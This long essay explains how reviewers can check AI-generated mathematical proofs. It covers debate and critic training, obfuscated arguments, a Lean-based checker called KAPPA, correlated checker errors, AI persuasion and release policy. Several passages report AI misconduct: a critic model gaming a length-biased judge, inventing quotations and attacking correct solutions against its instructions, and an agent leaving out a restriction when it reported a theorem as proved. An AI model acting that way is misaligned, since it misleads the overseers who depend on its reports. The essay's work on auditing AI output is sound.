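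The researchers then added a critic, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong. The solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7% and stayed near that level as training continued. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic achieved about 45% of the improvement that training on correct answers did.

The critic also learned to cheat. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. In some runs, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it was rewarded only for winning.

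A reviewer should therefore look up every passage a critic quotes, whatever the developer says about the critic's instructions. She should also be cautious about extending these results to long proofs, because Kenton and colleagues used problems with a definite final answer, and their judge ruled on that answer rather than on the reasoning.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

Debate depends on the honest system being able to locate the error. Sometimes it can detect that there is an error but can't locate it.

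A simple example is the number 2⁶⁷ − 1, which Lucas proved in 1876 is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 12 billion. The debater splits the numbers up to 12 billion into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

One of the ten claims is false. An honest opponent who has read Lucas knows this but has to guess which one. The debater splits the chosen range into ten again, and they repeat this until a single number is left. The judge checks whether that number is a factor, almost certainly finds that it isn't, and rules for the wrong side. Only one number in the original range would have exposed the lie, so the opponent's chance of reaching it by guessing was about 1 in 12 billion.

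Computers can now factor 2⁶⁷ − 1 immediately, but the same trick still works with the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, but neither knows a fast way to find its factors. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Obfuscated arguments arose naturally in experiments Beth Barnes reported in 2020, so an AI system may well produce them without planning to deceive.

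#### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game. The prover still splits the claim into parts, but its opponent, the estimator, now gives a probability for each part instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a part and label the estimator's probability as too high or too low.

A simplified round shows why this helps. The estimator gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. The dishonest prover picks a range and says that 10% is too high. If the range has no factor, the prover gains 0.1, the size of the estimator's error. If it has one, the prover loses 0.9. The prover doesn't know where the factor is, so its average gain is

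$$0.9\times 0.1-0.1\times 0.9=0$$

Now suppose the number really is prime and the estimator gives the same probabilities. An honest prover can say "too high" about any range and gain 0.1 every time. In the full game, the prover keeps splitting the part it chose, the possible rewards grow in each round, and a human judgement settles the last round.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- An honest prover can answer every part of its own argument correctly.
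- The human judgement on the smallest parts is right.
- Training reaches a point where neither system could do much better by changing its strategy.
- The conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on any part. If each part has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a chance of at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number.

The last assumption is called stability. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives ρ = 4. Mathematical proofs are much less stable because every step must be correct. In a proof with a million steps, the estimator could assign each step a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and an honest prover would gain only a millionth by objecting.

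If an argument has no stable version, the game rejects it even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake. They claim the game takes less work than checking everything only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts, so it suits weighing many pieces of evidence better than checking a long proof. The estimator's work can also grow more than eightfold with each part added to a round.

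Their theorem also needed checking. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

### KAPPA, a checker for statistics papers

A more practical approach is to make the checking agents produce evidence that a proof assistant can test. She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, describe software that does this for papers in statistical theory. (The name has nothing to do with Cohen's kappa.) For each numbered result in a paper:

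1. An agent translates the statement into Lean and lists the steps of the printed proof.
2. A second agent compares the translation with the paper before anyone tries to prove it. The software then records a fingerprint of the statement, so that any later change will show.
3. A third agent tries to prove each step by the paper's own route. If the paper doesn't justify a step, the agent leaves a gap there instead of finding another proof.
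4. An auditing agent recompiles everything and checks the fingerprints, the axioms and the assumptions used.
5. If an agent suspects an error, another looks for a counterexample, and a separate agent reviews the finding before KAPPA records it.

The third step addresses the problem in the Navier–Stokes files, where Lean had checked an argument that differed from the printed one. Each result gets one of four labels: verified, verified if certain named inputs are true, faulty, or unfinished.

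She and Wang tested KAPPA on 42 results in seven papers. They wrote four themselves, with 19 results and some deliberate errors, and prepared an answer key in advance. KAPPA gave a verdict the key allowed on 17 of the 19. The other three were published papers whose authors had later issued corrections. Given the uncorrected versions and no internet access, KAPPA found the published error in each.

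- One paper compares forecasters by a measure of evidence, and claims that its average is at most 1 whenever one stops collecting data. KAPPA constructed a case with a single fair coin in which the average is 5/4.
- Another proves a true theorem with an inequality that points the wrong way. In one case the faulty step implies that a probability is at least 5/3. KAPPA suggested a repair shorter than the authors' own.
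- The third concerns Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples. KAPPA found that a proof relies on a condition that fails when a parameter lies between 2 and about 2.585. The authors described the same gap in September 2026, seven years after publication.

The first two corrections may have been in the models' training data, but the third appeared after that data ended. However, She and Wang knew about the third correction when they chose which parts of the paper to check. KAPPA also reported nine problems that no correction mentions. She and Wang confirmed all nine by hand, including two theorems that are false as printed.

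#### What a single agent missed

She and Wang also gave the three published papers to one of the models that KAPPA uses, without the rest of the software. In one test it worked as a single agent with Lean, and in the other it answered in a chat without tools. It found all three published errors in both tests.

| On 23 published results | KAPPA | Single agent with Lean | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 23 | 20 | 21 |
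| Unconditional verdicts backed by a faithful Lean proof | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Verdicts with a hidden assumption, a narrower statement or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

The single agent's three wrong classifications were all in the longest paper, where it didn't notice that the statements were missing conditions. Two of those statements fail for a quantity that is always zero. The agent also reported a theorem as proved when its Lean file covered only one of two cases. It left this restriction out of its summary, so a reviewer would have had to read the file to notice.

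The single agent did better in one respect, by proving some facts that KAPPA deliberately left as conditions. Claude agents also graded the comparison, although She and Wang checked the grades. The 42 results are too few to estimate an error rate. A first check of a paper cost $10 to $65 and took one to three hours.

KAPPA relies on agents to judge whether the translated statements match the paper. The agents all run on models from one company, Anthropic, so they may overlook the same things.

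### When checkers make the same mistakes

Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, the share of flaws that all three miss is

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001$$

or 0.1%. If they all miss exactly the same flaws, the share is 10%, and the second and third checkers add nothing. Mistakes that checkers make together because they share training data, methods or assumptions are called correlated errors.

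A partial overlap is nearly as bad. Suppose all three checkers miss the same 8% of flaws, and each independently misses another 2%, for a total of 10%. Adding the second and third checkers then reduces the missed flaws from 10% to almost exactly 8%, when the reviewer may have expected 0.1%.

#### Measuring the overlap with planted flaws

The reviewer can measure the overlap by planting flaws, since she then knows what the checkers should find. In an invented trial, two checkers examine the same 200 planted flaws:

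| | Second checker finds it | Second checker misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First checker finds it | 174 | 6 |
| First checker misses it | 6 | 14 |

Suppose two AI checkers review work containing the same 200 flaws, and each misses 20, or 10%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 2 of the 200 (10% of 10%). If both actually miss 14, or 7%, then the second checker misses 70% of the flaws that the first one misses.

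With only 200 planted flaws, the true joint miss rate could plausibly be from 4% to 11%. Even if no flaw had escaped both checkers, the reviewer could only conclude that the rate was probably below 1.5% (3 divided by 200). To conclude that it was probably below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 planted flaws with no joint miss.

A reviewer can plant a flaw without understanding the subject. She can take a lemma that Lean has checked, delete one of its conditions, and ask an AI system for a counterexample to the altered version. If Lean accepts the counterexample, the altered lemma is false. She then puts the altered lemma in one copy of the text and leaves another copy unchanged, so she can also count the checker's false alarms.

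Planted flaws can be too easy to find. KAPPA, the single agent and the chat all found the deliberate errors in She and Wang's four short papers, and they differed only on the published research. A better test would use real errors identified in corrections published after the checkers' training data ended.

#### Choosing different checkers

Adding copies of a model is unlikely to help much. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven AI judges, and none of their ways of combining the judges significantly improved accuracy. When judges running on the same model discussed the question, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. A reviewer should therefore use checkers from different developers and collect each one's findings before it sees the others'. She should also include checks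 that aren't language models, such as a numerical simulation or a proof assistant's kernel.

### Persuasion as a hazard

A checker that talks with the reviewer can influence her judgement as well as inform it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first of four studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In another study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity.

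The AI systems' advantage came largely from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half per reply. When the researchers limited an AI to the debaters' speed and length, debaters who had also been coached did as well as the AI. A word limit similarly stopped the critic from overwhelming the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

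The participants judged policies, not proofs, so the study doesn't show that an AI system could persuade a referee to accept a false theorem. But the AI's advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, which is worrying for a reviewer who lacks the concepts behind a claim. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with bad objectives could influence the people who audit them.

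The reviewer can protect herself by accepting only a short written report from a checker and not discussing the verdict with it. She should also decide in advance what evidence would change her mind.

### What to ask of an AI checker

"This proof is wrong" and "this proof is correct" are both of little use from a checker she can't follow. She should ask for something she can test:

- **A located error.** The checker quotes the exact sentence or line that fails and names the later steps that depend on it.
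- **A counterexample.** It gives a specific case that meets every stated condition but violates the conclusion.
- **A runnable test.** It supplies a program or a Lean file, with the result to expect if the objection is right, and somebody runs it on a machine the checker doesn't control.

One of KAPPA's demonstration papers claims in a lemma that x² ≥ x for every real number x, because x and x − 1 always have the same sign. KAPPA gave x = ½ as a counterexample. A reader who doesn't know what the lemma is for can still calculate that x² is then ¼, which is less than ½.

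The reviewer should also check that the objection applies to the original claim. The Lean files against OpenAI's Connes result probably don't apply to that result. If the counterexample uses a concept she lacks, she can ask for a Lean proof that the counterexample meets the conditions in the original formal statement.

A checker that finds no flaw can't give the reviewer a counterexample, but it can list the steps it examined, and she can look at how it did on the planted flaws. If it catches 90% of flawed proofs and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones, then finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, in favour of the proof. If a second checker with the same error rates also finds nothing, she can multiply by another 9.5 only if the tests on planted flaws and unaltered copies showed that the two checkers err independently.

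## Deciding what to accept when full checking is out of reach

Even with good AI checkers, a reviewer may run out of time or specialists before examining every claim. She then has to decide how far to rely on a source whose reasoning she can't follow. People rely on doctors in this way when they take medical advice, and philosophers have studied when such reliance is reasonable.

### When it is rational to trust an expert

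In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig discussed a particle physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, so each took most of it on the others' word. Hardwig argued that someone can have good reasons to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, provided she has good reasons to think somebody else has it. A layperson who insists on working out such questions for herself will usually end up with worse beliefs than one who defers.

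But she needs some reason to think that this particular expert is reliable. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
2. how many other experts agree
3. what independent assessors think of each expert, including degrees and other credentials
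4. each expert's interests and biases
5. each expert's track record

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse can still check the prediction by looking at the sky when the eclipse is due.

### Goldman's list for an AI system

Judging a source by its track record also works well for AI systems, and the record is in some ways easier to collect than a human expert's. A reviewer can give a system 200 test problems in an afternoon, which few human experts would agree to.

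A reviewer can also use independent assessment, provided the assessors examined the claim. Before OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, it consulted a group of mathematicians about how to publish them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as "confirmed" by that group. But according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group stressed that its involvement did not validate the results.

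A reviewer can also consider the known interests behind a claim. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. A company in such a race has a motive to announce early and overstate novelty, so a reviewer should look for those faults first. The model's training matters too. Kenton and colleagues' critic model argued against correct solutions because it was rewarded for winning.

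Agreement among AI systems is weaker evidence. Goldman warned that a guru's followers add nothing to his testimony if they would repeat whatever he said. AI systems with similar training may be partly like those followers, so agreement among ten of them can be little more evidence than one system's answer.

Of the signs a novice can use to judge an expert, fluent argument loses the most value when the expert is an AI system, because a language model argues fluently whether or not it is right. Goldman suggested that a novice could watch which expert answers objections better, though he conceded that quick, smooth answers may only reflect a practised style.

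Mo gives three further reasons for trusting human experts: they lose their reputation if they bluff, their colleagues can punish misconduct, and anyone can question them. An AI system has no career to lose, and its answers to questions may not describe how it reached its result. Mo's contrast is a little too sharp, because the companies behind the systems have reputations. After OpenAI staff wrongly claimed in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, the head of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing" (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). But public embarrassment is a slow and unreliable way to find errors in hundreds of papers.

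### How to build a track record

The reviewer should draw a random sample of claims to examine, before anyone has picked out the impressive ones. Suppose she draws 60 of the 722 manuscripts and specialists find that 6 have a wrong main result. The best estimate of the failure rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 20%, which would be roughly 30 to 150 of the manuscripts. If the specialists can't reach a verdict on some, she should report those separately rather than count them as correct.

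She should also ask the system how confident it is in each answer, and score the replies. A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts:

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability that answer i is correct, and $o_i$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A perfect score is 0. If a system claims 95% confidence in each of ten proofs and only two are right, it scores (2 × 0.05² + 8 × 0.95²)/10, or about 0.72. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, and "20%" would have scored 0.16. The 20% answer matches the fraction of proofs that are right, but a reviewer would learn more from a system that gave high probabilities to the two correct proofs and low ones to the rest.

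A track record covers only claims of the same kind that were produced by the same procedure. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most of the October results came from one fixed procedure, but two of the most prominent, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, did not. Sixty sound manuscripts from the standard procedure would therefore be weak evidence that either of those two is correct.

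### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran a test of this kind called First Proof. They chose ten lemmas from their own unpublished papers and gave everyone a week to prove them with AI. In the organisers' own trials, publicly available models produced confident proofs of all ten, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed.

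The companies did better with unreleased systems. OpenAI at first thought six of its ten proofs were probably right, but withdrew one in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) after outside criticism. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* credits OpenAI with solving five problems and Google DeepMind with solving six, one of them disputed, and reports that the companies solved up to eight between them.

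No system had a success rate of eight out of ten. A user who had both companies' answers would have needed an expert to say which ones to keep. OpenAI also acknowledges that its staff picked the best of several attempts for some problems, and that it asked the model to clarify some proofs after experts had commented. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They would overstate a published result when citing it, or make a crucial mistake in the middle of a tedious calculation.

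For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves and had experts referee the answers. They tested ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses (programs that organise a model's work). *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. In several solutions, the failure to give credit was serious enough that the organisers would have called it plagiarism in a human's paper.

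### Two hundred conjectures chosen at random

First Proof's organisers picked problems they thought suitable, whereas Jenne and colleagues wanted to study ordinary conjectures. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints and used language models to remove those that seemed to be settled already, which left 1,924. They then drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

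GPT-5.6 Sol tried each conjecture first, with the full paper and web search. A stronger version of the same model then received the unresolved conjectures and the first attempts, and GPT-6 Astra Pro received the conjectures that were still unresolved. Each model had to answer "proof", "counterexample" or "unresolved". The median costs of the three attempts add up to about $3.

| Attempt | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed |
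|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| Second | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| Third | 92 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | | 70 | 55 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each answer then reviewed it, and 84% passed. No expert checked the answers, and Jenne and colleagues warn against treating the figures as rates of newly solved problems.

Their warning is justified, because a pass rate says little unless one knows how often the reviewer passes wrong answers. Suppose it passes 95% of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones. If q is the share of answers that are correct, then

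$$0.84=0.95\,q+b\,(1-q)$$

The 84% acceptance rate could mean that 109 answers (about 87%) were correct if reviewers accepted 10% of flawed answers, but only 33 (about 27%) if they accepted 80%. The researchers could have planted flaws to estimate how often reviewers accepted flawed answers.

A correct answer could also add little. A model reviewed the counterexamples from the first two attempts. It classed about 60% of those that had passed as ones any specialist would have tried, and many of them as exploiting a careless statement of the conjecture rather than refuting what its authors meant. One counterexample was a network with a single point. Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that a later preprint, or a revision of the original paper, had already settled.

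The unresolved attempts were fluently argued, contained a median of five to eight results with proofs, and gave readers the impression that a solution was close. But longer attempts, and those with more proved results, were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next round. In some cases, the next model reported that an earlier step was false.

### Showcases and missing failures

OpenAI described its August release as "a selection of ten results" but did not give the number of attempts, so a reviewer cannot tell from the release whether the ten successes came from 20 attempts or 10,000.

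The October release was better in this respect. OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, and it sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 groups of related results. If each group answers one problem, the model produced something publishable for about 9% of the problems. This figure measures output rather than accuracy, because OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to include. OpenAI also did not release the model or its prompts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted by Engadget, advised people to treat any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can replicate it.

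### Sixteen years of reading

Suppose a first audit of one manuscript takes a specialist five days. That is an assumption, and probably a generous one for papers that experts find unintelligible. The whole October release would need

$$722\times 5=3{,}610\ \text{days}$$

or about 16 years for one person who works 225 days a year. Sixteen specialists could finish in a year, but only if their fields matched the manuscripts and they did nothing else. OpenAI's model took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time for an average result.

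Even if half the manuscripts had formal proofs in Lean, and checking their statements took one day per manuscript instead of five, the audit would still take nearly ten years.

### What to audit first

When choosing what to read first, the reviewer should consider both how likely a result is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. If a paper has a 20% chance of error and nobody uses it, the expected number of affected papers is 0.2. If a paper has a 5% chance of error and 30 other papers rely on it, the expected number is about 1.5, so she should read that one first even though it is more likely to be correct. A result that engineers plan to use in an encryption system could deserve priority over both.

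According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the October release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Computer scientists have proved many theorems of the form "if this conjecture is true, no fast method can do better than a certain limit". Accepting the proof would remove the "if" from all of them, so a mistake in it would leave all the unconditional versions unsupported.

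The risk of error also grows when a result depends on other unchecked results. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warns in The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* that wrong results will spread as people build on them. If a new paper uses five unaudited results, each with an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

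She should still choose part of the audit at random. The results she picks for their importance may be better or worse than average, so she can't use them to estimate the failure rate of the rest. A producer who knew which manuscripts reviewers would read could also take care over those and neglect the others. With time for 60 audits, she might choose 40 by importance and 20 at random. If all 20 random ones were sound, the overall failure rate would probably be below 14%, which is still a loose bound. Mo recommends a similar division, with automatic checks on everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review of high-stakes claims.

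### Publish now, hold briefly, or digest first?

Mathematicians disagree about how much of this work should come before release. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which OpenAI consulted, favours prompt publication. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external board, but they set up an unpaid, independent body instead. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members have signed nothing limiting their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality.

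AGMAI urged companies to publish results promptly, along with the model, prompts and computing time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, opens with the stronger request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders can't use.

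Secrecy harms people working on the same problems. In September OpenAI announced that it had solved more than 100 open problems but did not name them, so a doctoral student could not tell whether hers was among them. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians hurried to publish their own AI-assisted work before the October release.

A short fixed hold would let a few experts catch errors and missing credit first, without the open-ended wait of the Yang–Mills review. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) includes review before submission among the standards that mathematical organisations might require. The declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, also calls for human descriptions of the central arguments and publication in peer-reviewed venues, which is closer to requiring that people digest a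 result first.

The 25 Fields medallists who published an open letter on 11 September put more weight on digesting results. They complained that companies rush to announce solutions, "leaving no time for a proper writeup" (Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*). They also feared that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected OpenAI's claim that the October release advanced mathematics and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*).

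In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists that mathematicians already accept arguments too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. He added that it may take "a village" to interpret an AI system's work. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such work can never be understood, but it doesn't answer the complaint about pace, since mathematicians had decades for the classification.

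OpenAI declined to stop its internal tests, saying it needs them to speed up the development of tools for mathematics and science. It published its manuscripts openly, and it records corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public. But its reason for testing unreleased models does not explain why it withheld the prompts, which would have helped outsiders judge how much people contributed.

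A company should probably follow separate rules for publishing manuscripts and announcing results. It should publish manuscripts at once, because waiting for outsiders to understand them would keep hundreds of papers from the specialists best able to do so. It should announce only what reviewers have confirmed. It should also report the number of attempts and the closest earlier work, and help pay for the audit, since immediate publication otherwise leaves readers with all the work and expense of checking. A short delay makes sense when publication could do harm, for example if a result breaks an encryption system that banks still use.

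### A graded verdict

When reviewers cannot fully check a result, they can record separately what people have established about it and what each finding permits, because "accepted" and "rejected" are too coarse.

| Grade | What someone has done | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Formally valid | Run the kernel and the six checks | Using the formal statement inside other Lean proofs |
| Statement confirmed | Read the definitions and run acceptance tests | With a valid proof, citing the announced theorem as true |
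| Argument understood | Explained the main steps and adapted them to a new case | Teaching the argument and reusing its method |
| Independently reproduced | Rebuilt the proof with a second kernel, or repeated the experiment, without the producer's help | Relying on the result without trusting the producer |
| Safe to build on | Judged that the other grades are enough for a particular use | That use, until someone finds an error |

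A result can earn these grades in any order. Before Lean, specialists understood nearly all accepted theorems without a formal check. An experimental claim has no formal proof, so its reviewer leaves the first grade blank and relies mostly on reproduction. In late October, 32 mathematicians at a Harvard summit similarly recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice rather than replace it (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026). They also called for curated repositories of mathematics, which would be a natural place to publish grades.

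The last grade depends on the stakes. If relying on a true result brings a gain G, and relying on a false one brings a loss L, it is worth relying on the result when the probability p that it is true satisfies

$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If accepting a false claim would lose as much as accepting a true one would gain, accepting is worthwhile when the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. That may be enough for a mathematician choosing what to work on next. If the loss would be 50 times the gain, she needs the claim to be more than 98% likely. She can calculate either threshold without understanding the argument, but understanding matters if she wants to extend the method or know where a scientific theory will stop working.

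Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis earns the first two grades, and its independent certification is close to a reproduction. Number theorists can therefore drop the words "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" from their theorems before the third grade is filled in. The reviewer should grade each claim separately. For the enzyme system that Anthropic announced, for example, the DNA repeats deserve a much higher grade than their suggested use in gene editing. The reviewer should also sign and date the form and name the version she examined, because a corrected manuscript may contain a new mistake.

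A manuscript with no grades can still be useful. A mathematician can prove a theorem that begins "if the main result of this manuscript is correct", as number theorists have done with the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century. If the manuscript turns out to be wrong, her readers will know which of her theorems they can no longer use.
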